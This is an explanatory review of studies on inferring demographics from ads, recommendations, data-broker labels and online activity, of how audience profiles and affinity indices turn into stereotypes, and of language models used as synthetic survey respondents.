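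The model's mistakes about gender again followed stereotypes. It labelled women as men when they searched for motorcycles, whiskey or technical certificates, and men as women when they searched for romantic Bollywood songs or crafts. It also made mistakes about income because high earners mostly search for ordinary things and students look up products they can't afford.

### Ads and recommendations

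The ads a person sees reflect what a platform has guessed about them, so someone who sees only the ads might be able to infer those guesses. *When Ads Become Profiles* tests this with 435,314 Facebook ads that 891 Australian volunteers saw between 2021 and 2023. A browser plug-in recorded the ads, and the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad in words, guessed the user's traits from each browsing session, and then made a final guess from its notes on all of that user's sessions.

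The researchers compared these final guesses with "strong census-based priors", one of which was to always guess the most common answer in Australia's census or election study. But the volunteers were not typical Australians, so the last column below gives the score for always guessing the most common answer among the volunteers, calculated from their questionnaire answers.

| Trait | Gemini, all sessions | Most common answer in Australia | Most common answer among volunteers |
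|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 36% | 64% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Education | 45% | 22% | 42% |
| Party preference | 40% | 3% | 37% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 9% | 16% |

The model's advantage in guessing party preference depends heavily on the baseline. The researchers call the model "dramatically better" than the baselines, but the national baseline was to guess the conservative Coalition, which only 28 of the 891 volunteers preferred. The model is three percentage points more accurate than guessing "Labor" for everyone. It also identified some supporters of other parties, which a constant guess of Labor can't do, and a stranger wouldn't know to guess Labor without knowing that the volunteers leaned left.

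The model did much better on age, where it was right twice as often as either constant guess and missed by less than one bracket on average. It also clearly beat constant guessing on gender. For income, it picked the right bracket less often than a constant guess would have. But its average miss was 2.7 brackets, compared with 3.1 for the most common census answer, so the ads may weakly indicate who is richer.

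Given a single session, Gemini guessed gender correctly in 59% of cases, age in 20%, income in 10% and education in 43%. These figures are at most barely better than those in the last column of the table, though the comparison is rough because some volunteers contributed many more sessions than others. The claim that "actionable profiling is feasible even within short observation windows" is therefore hard to accept for this model.

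The paper also compared the models with six people, who looked at the ads from 100 sessions and guessed gender correctly 74% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the researchers used for the full study, scored 60%. Newer models did as well as the people, with GPT-5 at 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75%; with only 100 sessions, differences of one or two points are too small to be meaningful. Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than the people on education (51% against 34%) and employment (53% against 38%), but neither people nor models did well on income. The comparison also needs care because the people saw pictures while the models read written descriptions.

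The paper's better argument for concern is that its method was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than human guessing, so even a mediocre method can label a very large number of people.

Recommendations pose a similar risk because they also reflect a platform's profile of a user. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, guessed traits from the 20 items a system recommended to each user. Their best accuracy for gender was 76% on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, and 65% on LastFM, a dataset of music listening. On MovieLens, their best accuracy was 47% for age, split into seven bands, and 21% for occupation, split into 21 categories.

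About 72% of MovieLens users are men, however, so the 76% is a modest gain over always guessing "man". Reaching it also required the genders of 90% of the other users and the viewing records of as many. With only the recommendation lists and other users' genders, the best method reached 71%, which is no better than always guessing "man".

For *The Neighborhood*, a paper for a 2026 social media conference, Yu, Símon and Wilson had participants create a profile on an invented social network full of bots and spend at least five minutes posting, liking and commenting. Those who agreed then received a report of what GPT-4o had inferred about them. It was right about gender 78% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from chance in an almost evenly split sample, and right about age 43% of the time. According to participants' feedback, it tended to guess too young, which matters when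 a service uses such guesses to check ages.

More active participants tended to get slightly better reports (the correlation was 0.09), but those who clicked more than 25 times got worse ones, apparently because many had liked posts indiscriminately. The study can't separate what was inferred from behaviour from what was read directly from profiles, since some participants had stated their location in their profile and a few had entered false details on purpose.

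### The labels that advertisers buy

Advertisers can also buy ready-made audiences, such as "men aged 25 to 34", from data brokers. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, checked how often such labels are right.

Researchers asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the ads reached men in this group, who made up 26.5% of internet users. The share ranged from 40% to 72% across the platforms.

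They then checked the brokers' own labels against a survey panel, and the results were much worse. Across 14 brokers, the label "male" was right 42% of the time on average, ranging from 26% to 63%. Neumann and colleagues point out that chance would give about 50%. That figure assumes equal numbers of men and women, and if the panel had more women, random picks would also be right less than 50% of the time. Even so, advertisers were paying for a label that was wrong more often than right. Age labels were somewhat more accurate than chance. Of the people labelled 25 to 34, 26% were that age, compared with 18% of internet users.

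Shared devices explain part of the problem, because a broker that tracks a family computer has to describe one person from the behaviour of several. The "male" label was right 37% of the time in households with children and 51% of the time in households without.

Labels for interests were more accurate. Survey answers confirmed "sports interested" for 87% of the people who had that label, "fitness interested" for 82% and "travel interested" for 73%. But these labels are easy to get right. Anyone who played, followed, attended or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested in it. About 67% of Australians are interested in sport anyway, and the figures for fitness and travel are 48% and 56%.

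These tests are old, and the market has changed since, but other checks give little reason for confidence. Bizcommunity's *Digital footprints not as reliable as believed warns new marketing study* describes an analysis of 151,032 ad impressions in which 36% of users were labelled both male and female. Of the users labelled under 34, 28% were also labelled over 55. This check needs no survey, because contradictory labels can't both be right unless several people share a device. When the analysts did ask people about themselves, the purchased segments fitted no better than the full sample.

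*NumberEight finds IP targeting misreads Fashion Battle audience by 31 points* (Rijo, 2026) reports the newest comparison. Data based on internet addresses put the audience of a mobile game called Fashion Battle at 51% female, while NumberEight's own model put it at 82%. An address often covers a whole household, so such data could plausibly drift towards an even split. But the 82% is also an estimate, not a count of players, and NumberEight has an interest in the result because it sells the rival method.

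In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, a study of audiences of IT decision-makers, Neumann and Tucker found that either demographic data a publisher had collected itself or the context of an ad outperformed both brokers' segments and random selection.

Profiles can be wrong about more than age and gender. A marketer named Lowcock told The Record that brokers' profiles described him as a heavy drinker, a smoker and a keen participant in extreme sports. He is none of these, and he worried that insurers might use such labels to set his premiums.

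Data brokers make more mistakes about some groups than others. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, examined Experian's records of adults in North Carolina. Younger people, ethnic minorities and residents of poorer areas were less likely to appear in the data, and their details were more often wrong when they did. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, found a similar pattern in five field tests with 15 brokers. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy seemed to depend instead on how much time people spent online and how many devices they owned.

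When a system has little data on a user, it relies more on general assumptions. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave language models only usernames on X. On invented accounts with only about 30 posts each, the models relied on names and profile pictures, and their guesses showed gender and political biases. These biases largely disappeared with real, more active users. The test was small because X suspended all but 27 of the invented accounts. More data also doesn't always prevent errors, since Zaman and Garimella's model still missed half of the women when given their entire histories.

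### Small groups and corrected totals

When a group is small, even a fairly accurate system can flag more non-members than members. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users, and a system flags 90% of its members but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it flags 45 of the 50 members and 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 people it flags belong to the group, a precision of 32%.

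The group also appears to make up 14% of users when it is really 5%. An audience profile based on the 140 would mostly describe people outside the group. The same problem would affect the Facebook Likes model when it predicts which men are gay, and it will affect any system that searches for a small religious or ethnic minority.

The correction that recovered a forum's share of women in the previous section also works here. Its general form is:

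true share = (apparent share − false-flag rate) ÷ (recall − false-flag rate)

Here that is (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%), or 5%. As before, this corrects only the count, which depends on how many errors there are. It doesn't identify which 95 of the 140 people are mislabelled.

For small groups, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-flag rate. If the system flags 10% of non-members but the analyst believes it flags 8%, the estimate rises from 5% to 7.3%. If the analyst assumes 12%, the estimate falls to 2.6%, and at 15% it becomes negative.

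Zaman and Garimella's figures provide a realistic test of the formula, although they didn't use the figures this way. Their model labelled 237 of the 1,057 participants (22%) as women, when 34% were women. It correctly labelled 50.3% of the women and mislabelled 8.0% of the men. With these rates, the formula must return the true 34%, because the rates come from the same people.

Error rates from the full sample don't transfer to the 212 Indians who donated several histories. From their ChatGPT messages, the model labelled 25 of them (11.8%) as women, when the true figure was 17.9%. Correcting the 11.8% with the full sample's error rates would lower it to 8.9%, further from the truth, because the model wrongly labelled only 3% of the men in this group as women.

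The analyst therefore has to measure the error rates in the population they want to count. A survey of a few hundred randomly chosen users could supply those rates, but it would also estimate the group's share directly. The guesses would then be useful mainly for making that estimate more precise.

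## What do the profiles show about how groups' interests differ?

Researchers can keep wrong guesses about who belongs to a group out of its profile by asking people who have stated their group what they watch, buy and believe. These surveys show that most single interests differ only modestly between groups, but many interests combined often reveal a person's group. Profiles based on clicks are harder to interpret because clicks also depend on who joins the platform and what it shows them.

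### Guessing income from films, mustard and phones

*Coming Apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2023) defines the cultural distance between two groups as the share of people whose group a program can correctly guess from their habits. The groups are the same size, so 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means the habits identify everyone's group.

Bertrand and Kamenica's main source is a yearly survey of 15,000 to 22,000 Americans, which ran from 1992 to 2016. It covered roughly 1,000 films, TV shows and magazines and more than 7,000 products and brands. Other surveys covered attitudes since 1976 and use of time since 1965, and baby names came from California's birth records. For each year, the researchers drew equal numbers of people from the two groups, trained three algorithms on 70% of them and combined the predictions. They then counted the correct guesses among the other 30%. They kept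 the sample size constant from year to year, since a larger sample would improve the guesses even if nobody's habits had changed.

For income, they compared households in the top quarter with households of the same type in the bottom quarter. The July 2020 version of the paper gives these results:

| What the program knows | Correct guesses of "rich" or "poor" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Whether the person saw *Jerry Maguire* (1998) | 58.7% |
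| Whether the household used Grey Poupon mustard (1992) | 61.5% |
| Whether the person owned an iPhone (2016) | 69.8% |
| All films, TV shows and magazines | about 80% |
| All products and brands | 85% to 89% |

*Jerry Maguire* was the most informative film of its year, and no brand in any year was more informative than the iPhone in 2016. For a single yes-or-no question, the accuracy translates directly into a gap between the groups:

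accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of the rich who say yes − share of the poor who say yes)

The gap for *Jerry Maguire* was therefore about 17 percentage points. The accuracy depends only on this difference, so the film's audience might have included 30% of the rich and 13% of the poor, or 60% and 43%. The gap for the iPhone was large, at about 40 points, but someone who guessed income from the phone alone would still have been wrong three times in ten.

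The 80% and 89% come from an easier task than the income test in the previous section, where Gemini picked the right one of 12 brackets only 9% of the time. Bertrand and Kamenica's program had only two answers to choose from, and they left out the middle half of the population, whose habits presumably resemble those of both ends.

### Which groups have grown apart

Most of the distances barely changed over the decades. The exceptions are mainly in attitudes, such as views on religion, the police and government spending. The table shows how often the program guessed each group correctly from attitudes alone.

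| Groups | 1976 | 1996 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | 74.8% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| More or less educated | 71.1% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| Men or women | 73.1% | 70.2% | 69.2% |
| White or non-white | 80.1% | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| Liberal or conservative | 68.5% | 74.2% | 81.0% |

The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the samples ranged from 228 people for race to 984 for gender and a program learns less from a small sample, so the trend within each row is more informative. Liberals and conservatives moved apart on nearly every subject, most of all on religion and on marriage, sex and abortion, but their purchases and media habits did not diverge between 1994 and 2009, the years with usable data.

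The overall figure for race combines opposite trends. White and non-white Americans became harder to tell apart by their views on government spending (from 74% to 57%) but easier to tell apart by their views on law enforcement (from 62% to 70%). Their purchases also diverged. The program correctly predicted race from purchases 79% of the time in 1992 and 87% in 2016, with most of the increase before the mid-2000s.

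Men and women who worked full time grew more similar in how they spent their days between 1965 and 1995, and then the change stopped. Differences by education stayed about the same on every measure, including the names mothers gave their babies.

The interests that distinguish two groups can change even when the distance between the groups stays the same. In 2001, the TV programmes that best separated liberals from conservatives included college football and *Will & Grace*. By 2009, the top three were all on Fox News. A profile that lists particular shows or brands will therefore go out of date, and the newest of these data are now ten years old.

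### Predictability is not the size of a difference

A program can tell two groups apart even when their tastes are nearly the same, which is the obvious objection to this measure. Suppose a survey asks 400 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and on each one 52.5% of one group and 47.5% of the other say yes. Guessing a person's group from one answer would be right only 52.5% of the time. A program that adds up all 400 answers would be right about 84% of the time, because the small differences accumulate while the random variation partly cancels out.

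Despite the 84% success rate, the people in this example are hardly more like their own group than like the other one. On average, two members of the same group would give the same answer to 200.5 of the 400 questions, and two people from different groups would agree on 199.5, a difference nobody would notice in conversation.

A few items alone can also produce a high score. The program guessed gender from purchases almost perfectly in every year, largely because of cosmetics and personal care products. In 2004, for example, 76% of the women in the survey used lipstick or lip gloss. Because the score was near 100%, it could not have shown a change in how men and women shop for anything else.

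The measure also ignores how similar the items are, a weakness Bertrand and Kamenica discuss. If one group drinks vodka, another Sprite and a third 7 Up, the measure puts all three equally far apart, although Sprite and 7 Up are almost the same drink. It also treats a preference for Fox News like a preference for football, even if the first matters more to how people get along.

They checked their results with a second measure, Euclidean distance, and found much the same trends. They squared the difference between the two groups' average answers to each question, averaged the squares and took the square root. In the invented survey this gives 5 percentage points, however many questions there are, so it is closer to the ordinary meaning of a "difference". They also found the same trends whether they used brands or broader products, such as mustard in general, which partly addresses the problem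 of Sprite and 7 Up.

These checks make the finding of stable distances more convincing, but the 80% figure still doesn't measure how much rich and poor people's tastes differ. Some of the gap isn't about taste, since poor households presumably lack dishwashers because they can't afford them or have no room.

### Politics and taste on Facebook

Comparing liberals with conservatives is a good way to test whether a divide extends to everyday tastes. In *What's Not to Like?*, Praet, Guess and colleagues (2022) analysed the 5,155 Facebook pages that at least 30 of their 1,230 American participants had liked. The participants had stated their politics in a 2016 survey and agreed to share their Facebook data.

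For each page, they compared the mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives among people who liked it with the mix among people who didn't. They expressed the result as Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if liking the page is perfectly linked to ideology.

| Type of page | Average score |
|---|---|
| Politics | 0.22 |
| Partisan news | 0.18 |
| Other news | 0.15 |
| Identity and religion | 0.12 |
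| Music | 0.06 |
| Sports | 0.05 |
| Food and drink | 0.04 |

The score for food and drink is effectively zero. Only about 1,030 participants placed themselves on the ideological scale, and in a sample of that size, a page whose fans had nothing in common politically would still score about 0.04 on average by chance.

Even some restaurant and ice cream brands were exceptions. Chick-fil-A, a fast-food chain whose owner had publicly opposed same-sex marriage, scored 0.17 and had a conservative following. Ben & Jerry's, which campaigns for progressive causes, scored 0.09 and attracted more liberals. Praet and colleagues suggest that people remember vivid cases like these and overestimate how much politics divides everyday life.

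The study leaves out less popular pages, which received about three quarters of all the likes, and a page for a local hunting club may well have a more one-sided audience than a page for a supermarket. But the participants were more interested in politics than most Americans, so the researchers think they overestimated the division, if anything.

Bertrand and Kamenica could correctly guess ideology from purchases a little over 70% of the time, which is consistent with the finding that shopping and food are barely political. As in the invented survey, thousands of purchases that are each slightly more common on the left or the right are together enough for a fairly good guess, but an advertiser who looked at any one of them would find customers of every political persuasion.

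### Placing Reddit communities on a scale

Many platforms have no record of their users' demographic groups, so some researchers describe communities instead of people. *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2020) does this for the 10,006 largest communities on Reddit. It uses 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018, but only to see who commented where.

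They built an embedding in which communities are close together if similar people comment in them. For the gender scale, they started with two communities that serve the same purpose for different people, AskMen and AskWomen, and calculated the direction from one to the other. They found nine more pairs of similar communities that differed in nearly the same direction, and averaged all ten. A community's score is its average similarity to the communities at one end minus its average similarity to those at the other. The age scale started from the communities teenagers and RedditForGrownups, and the political scale from democrats and Conservative.

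Cinus and colleagues found that naive Bayes was better than this type of scale at guessing individuals' traits, but the scale passed several tests as a description of communities. The gender scores of occupational communities correlated strongly with the share of women in those jobs (0.89). The political scores of city communities correlated much less with local votes in the 2016 presidential election (0.39).

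The scores show that interests on Reddit differ by gender. If gender were unrelated to topic, about 20% of the communities on any subject would fall in the most feminine fifth of the site's communities. Among communities about personal matters, 77% did. Programming communities leaned masculine, though less strongly, with 36% in the most masculine fifth. Every broad subject also had communities on both sides of the average, so the label "masculine" would be wrong for many programming communities.

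Waller and Anderson stress that the scale measures a community's association with other communities, so a feminine score is not a count of women. Two forums can end up close together without sharing any members if both overlap with AskMen. The score is also relative to the rest of Reddit. On a site where most users were men, a forum could be in the most feminine fifth and still have more men than women.

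### ChatGPT users by first name

Chatbot companies have started to publish profiles of their own users. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief economist Ronnie Chatterji and his colleagues released *How People Use ChatGPT*, which inferred gender from first names. About 80% of active users in the first months after ChatGPT's 2022 launch had typically masculine names. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

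According to the news site DESIblitz, the study also found that people with feminine names used ChatGPT more for writing and practical guidance, while people with masculine names used it more for technical help and multimedia, such as images.

OpenAI has updated these figures several times. By June 2026, people with feminine names accounted for most usage worldwide, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The split varied widely by country, with feminine names well ahead in Brazil, Colombia and Poland, and masculine names well ahead in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali.

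The method leaves out everyone whose name isn't clearly masculine or feminine. In the first version of its public dataset, OpenAI accepted a name only if more than 95% of people with that name are of one gender. It also omits a country from its comparison of users if it can't classify at least half of the users' names there. This makes the remaining guesses more reliable, but people with unclassified names may differ from the rest. If they were a fifth of all users and 40% of them were women, the share of women among all users would be 49.6% instead of 52%, and women would no longer be the majority. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) likewise warns that names can indicate broad trends but don't measure gender accurately.

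The data also exclude company accounts, so they probably understate professional and technical use. If men and women differ in how often they have company accounts, the comparison between them will be skewed too.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, reports what share of the messages on each topic came from people with feminine names. It does not report what share of those people's messages were about the topic, and readers can easily confuse the two. If people with feminine names send 60% of all translation requests, translation could still be only 3% of what they ask for. Because the figures count messages, someone who sends a hundred a day has a hundred times as much influence on the profile as someone who sends one.

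### Why engagement is not preference

Even a profile with no wrong labels describes what people did on a particular platform, which may be a poor guide to what they like. For example, Waller and Anderson found that Reddit's younger communities leaned to the right and its older ones to the left. American voters showed the opposite pattern in 2016, when people aged 18 to 29 preferred Clinton to Trump by 58% to 28%. Using Reddit to profile young Americans' politics would therefore have got the direction wrong.

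A group's profile can also change because new people arrive. When political discussion on Reddit moved sharply towards the extremes in 2016, users new to political discussion there contributed a disproportionate share of the change. Some users did become more extreme, but even at the peak only 11% had shifted substantially in a year. ChatGPT's early users were mostly men, and a list of their favourite topics would have described early adopters of chatbots better than men in general.

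People's behaviour also depends on who can see it. A Facebook like is visible to friends, so it can be a public statement as well as a sign of interest. Praet and colleagues found little overlap between the news pages that liberals and conservatives liked, and they contrast this with an earlier study of web browsing that found much more overlap in the news the two groups read. They think that some people like news pages partly to signal their identity. People may also read a site every day without ever liking its page.

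People do many things on platforms out of need rather than taste. They search for tax forms because they have to pay tax, and they ask a chatbot about spreadsheets because of their jobs. Shared accounts also mix in other people's interests, as when Walter's granddaughter watched nursery rhymes.

The platform itself has the most systematic influence, because people can only click on what they see. Suppose women and men enjoy knitting videos equally, and 20% of each group who see one will watch it to the end. On the assumption that knitting is for women, the platform shows a video to 40% of women and 10% of men. Then 8% of women and 2% of men watch it to the end, and knitting looks four times as popular among women as among men in the engagement data.

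If the platform divides the next month's showings in proportion to these views, it will again choose 40% of women and 10% of men. The data will seem to confirm the false assumption every month, because that assumption determined who was shown the videos. If the platform shows the videos only to the group that watched more, the figures will include no men.

Waller and Anderson chose Reddit partly to avoid this problem. During the years they studied, the site made little use of personalised recommendations, and people mostly found communities by themselves. They argue that records from Facebook, Twitter and Amazon mix users' choices with the effects of recommendation algorithms.

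Sapiezynski and colleagues ran one round of a similar process in their lookalike experiment, and a half-male list led to an audience that was about 70% male. If an advertiser used the people reached by one ad as the list for the next, the audience would probably become even more male, though the advertiser would have learned nothing about what women want. With only one round, the experiment can't show how far the skew would go.

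A platform can separate taste from exposure by showing some items to random users. If it showed the knitting video to 1,000 women and 1,000 men chosen at random, about 200 of each would watch it to the end, and the apparent difference between the groups would disappear.

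## When does an accurate profile become a stereotype?

A profile with correct labels and a fair sample can still give readers a false idea of a group if they mistake the interests that set the group apart for the interests most of its members have. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) describes this mistake with a formula, and the tools advertisers use to study audiences rank interests in almost the same way.

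### Why people think Floridians are old

Many Americans picture Florida's residents as elderly, but only about 17% were elderly in the 2010 census. Bordalo and colleagues argue that old people come to mind first because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of old people. Following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, they measure how "representative" a trait is of a group by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of the group with the trait divided by the share of a comparison group with it.

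In their model, people have the true shares stored in memory but give extra weight to traits with a high ratio. In one version, the calculation is:

believed share = true share × ratio^θ, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%

If θ (theta) is 0, beliefs are accurate. The higher θ is, the more the distinctive traits dominate. The table applies this to the ages given in an earlier version of the paper by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2014). The θ of 3 is arbitrary and used for illustration.

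| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share in Florida if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | 20.7% | 23.5% | 0.88 | 12.5% |
| 19 to 64 | 61.1% | 62.8% | 0.97 | 49.8% |
| 65 and over | 18.2% | 13.7% | 1.33 | 37.7% |

People believe Florida's share of elderly residents is twice what it is. They are right that Florida is older than the country as a whole, which Bordalo and colleagues call a "kernel of truth".

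Stereotypes of this kind mislead most when two groups are similar, because they share the same most common trait, and the trait that distinguishes them may be rare. When groups differ a lot, the distinctive trait can also be the most common one. For example, it is fairly accurate to think of Swedes as blond compared with other Europeans. Most individual interests are only modestly more common in one demographic group than in another, so audience profiles usually resemble the Florida case more than the Swedish one.

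The stereotype also depends on the comparison group. The Irish stand out from Europeans in general for red hair, though only about 10% of Irish people have it, but they stand out from the Scots more for being Catholic.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing 301 participants cartoons of 25 girls next to 25 boys for 15 seconds. For about half the participants, each group wore 13 purple T-shirts and 12 green ones. For the rest, the girls' shirts were the same but the boys' green shirts were blue, so only girls wore green. When both groups wore the same colours, 35% of participants wrongly named the less common colour as the most common. When that colour was unique to one group, 46% did.

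The effect is real but modest, and it varied: across all the experiments of this kind, which had more than 1,000 participants, eight of eleven samples showed an effect in the predicted direction. The participants had no prejudices about T-shirts, so the experiment is a clean test of memory but a poor guide to how strong the effect is for real social groups.

To study real groups, Bordalo and colleagues used surveys in which Americans gave their own political views and guessed the other side's. In 109 of 111 comparisons, people overestimated the gap between left and right, by an average of 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points. For example, conservatives rated the moral importance of caring for the weak at 4.21 out of 6, but people guessed 3.15.

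The evidence from 66 of the comparisons is weaker because the question was about the Democratic and Republican parties, while the researchers checked the answers against the views of ordinary liberals and conservatives. A party can be more extreme than its supporters, so some of those answers may have been right. But in the other 45 comparisons, the question was about a "typical" liberal or conservative, and the exaggeration was slightly larger.

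### What an affinity index of 288 means

Audience tools deliberately report a similar ratio, the affinity index, which is the share of a group with an interest divided by the share of the whole population with it, times 100. Google's *About your data insights*, a help page for advertisers, gives an example in which 22.5% of a website's visitors are in the market for bicycles, compared with 6.48% of Americans, an index of 347. Google sensibly suggests advertising to more people who want bicycles, but more than three quarters of the site's visitors aren't in the market for one.

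A hypothetical platform has 10,000 users, of whom 1,300 (13%) are 60 or older. Of these older users, 8% follow birdwatching, compared with 2% of younger users.

| | Follow birdwatching | Don't follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 and over | 104 | 1,196 | 1,300 |
| Under 60 | 174 | 8,526 | 8,700 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Across the platform, 2.78% of users follow birdwatching, compared with 8% of the older group, so the group's affinity index is 8 ÷ 2.78 × 100, or about 288. Birdwatching could easily top the list of this group's interests. Yet 92% of the group don't follow it, and 174 of the topic's 278 followers (63%) are under 60. Assuming that older users are birdwatchers, or that birdwatchers are old, would therefore be wrong in most cases.

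Bordalo and colleagues' ratio for the same figures is 8 ÷ 2, or 4, because it compares the group with everyone outside it. The scores differ in size, but for any one group, both measures rank interests in the same order. A list sorted by affinity index therefore puts first the same interests that, in the model, people already overestimate.

The order changes with the comparison group, for example when an analyst compares the same older users with people in their fifties instead of with the whole platform.

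| Interest | Aged 60 and over | All users | Index | Aged 50 to 59 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatching | 8% | 2.78% | 288 | 7% | 114 |
| Nursery rhymes | 12% | 8% | 150 | 4% | 300 |
| Cooking | 60% | 55% | 109 | 58% | 103 |

People in their fifties like birdwatching nearly as much as the older users do, but many of them have grown-up children and no grandchildren yet. Nursery rhymes therefore move to the top of the ranking, even though nothing about the older users has changed. Cooking comes last both times, although it is the only one of the three interests that most of the older users have.

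Some tools change the comparison group when the user applies a filter. Audiense's *3.3.2 Interests Section*, a guide to one such tool, describes a "global" affinity score, which compares an audience with an entire social network, and a "local" one, which compares it with users in a chosen place. In that guide, "affinity" means how many times more likely an audience is to have an interest than the comparison group. In another of the company's guides, *What does order by uniqueness or affinity mean*, sorting by affinity lists the accounts that most of the audience follows, while sorting by "uniqueness" lists the accounts that stand out. Someone who uses both tools could therefore mistake a ratio for the percentage of the audience that shares an interest.

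SparkToro's *What does the Affinity score mean?* advises customers to focus on how far a score is above the national average, because popular websites score high with almost any audience. This helps customers decide where to buy an ad, since a birdwatching site will reach older users more efficiently than a cooking site, but it is a poor way to find out what older users are like.

### How a table becomes a type of person

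Small samples exaggerate differences between groups, even when the analyst reads the numbers correctly. Suppose an analyst looks at 100 members of a group and 500 topics, and each topic is followed by 2% of people both in the group and outside it. By luck alone, about 25 of the topics will have five or more followers in the sample, which gives an index of 250 or higher. Those topics will fill the top of the list, although the group as a whole is no more likely to follow them than anyone else.

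Google shows no insights for lists with fewer than 1,000 active users, which removes most of this noise for topics with a 2% following but not for rarer ones. If one user in 1,000 follows a topic, a list of 1,000 still has about an 8% chance of including three or more followers, which gives an index of at least 300. Ratios also make rare interests look important because one extra percentage point doubles a 1% share but barely changes a 50% share.

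The next step is to name the segment. "Over-60s: birdwatching" is shorter than "8% of over-60s follow birdwatching", but readers will probably take it to mean something closer to "older people like birdwatching". The psychologists Bian and Cimpian call such statements generic beliefs, and point out that people accept them on very little evidence. For example, most people agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. Most don't agree that books are paperbacks, even though the majority of books are. In experiments, people who heard an unfamiliar generic statement assumed that it was true of more than 90% of the category. The shorter label can therefore lead readers to attribute an interest in birdwatching to nearly everyone over 60, when only 8% follow it.

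Generic statements also suggest that a trait is part of a group's nature, and a counterexample doesn't easily change people's belief in them. A reader who believes that older people like birdwatching won't change their mind after meeting Walter, who is 61 and prefers knitting.

An accurate profile can become a stereotype when somebody applies it to one person. Walter has an 8% chance of following birdwatching, so he probably doesn't. If a platform fills his feed with birdwatching posts anyway, it treats something true of 104 people in his group as true of all 1,300.

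A persona combines several such facts into one imaginary customer. Google's help page describes an outdoor clothing company whose report shows that its typical buyers are women, are aged 25 to 44, love the outdoors, mostly use mobile devices and are shopping for shoes. The company then designs a campaign for "this audience profile". But each fact comes from a separate line of the report, so the persona could describe a small minority of customers even if each fact is true of most of them. If each were true of 60% of buyers and the facts were independent, only about 8% of buyers would have all five traits (0.6⁵). The real share would be higher if the traits tend to occur together, but the report doesn't give it.

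### Language models that play a group

Some companies now also ask a language model to play the persona and answer questions. They sell these synthetic respondents as a cheap substitute for surveys.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 Americans. They told each model to answer as someone with one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman, a member of Generation Z or a person with impaired vision, and collected 100 answers to each question. They also asked people outside some of these groups to answer as if they were members, to see whether the models sounded more like members or outsiders.

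For several identities, the models sounded more like outsiders than members of the group. When GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it talked about not being able to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers think this happens because text that mentions an identity is often written about the group rather than by its members. The problem was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and it hardly appeared in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

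The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Training rewards a model for likely text, so it tends to give the most typical answer. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Prompting with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often worked better than using the label "Black man", but didn't solve the problem.

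These models date from 2023, and the researchers predicted that newer ones trained in the same way would have the same faults. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two large attitude surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. They gave each model a real respondent's demographic details, asked for that person's answer, and measured how much of the variation in answers the person's group explained.

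Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. That case is extreme, and for the typical American question the models' figure was about 3 to 10 percentage points too high. Larger models were no better than the smallest one. A model that gives only its single best guess will also make a group look more uniform than it is, but the exaggeration appeared even when the models gave probabilities.

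A marketing team that relied on these answers to find the group most in favour of something would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. The models also produced large gaps between groups whose real answers were almost the same. On the American survey, no model predicted a person's answer better than a table of the most common answers among people with similar demographics. On the international survey, every model did clearly worse than the table.

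*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The details in a persona explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers were sometimes at least as varied as people's, but they differed mostly between personas and much less among people who fit the same one.

More personal data may not be enough to prevent stereotyping. Digital twins are synthetic respondents built from a real person's earlier answers or interviews. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions an early study of over 1,000 people that found encouraging accuracy. But according to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), a later and broader study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between twins and the people they copied.

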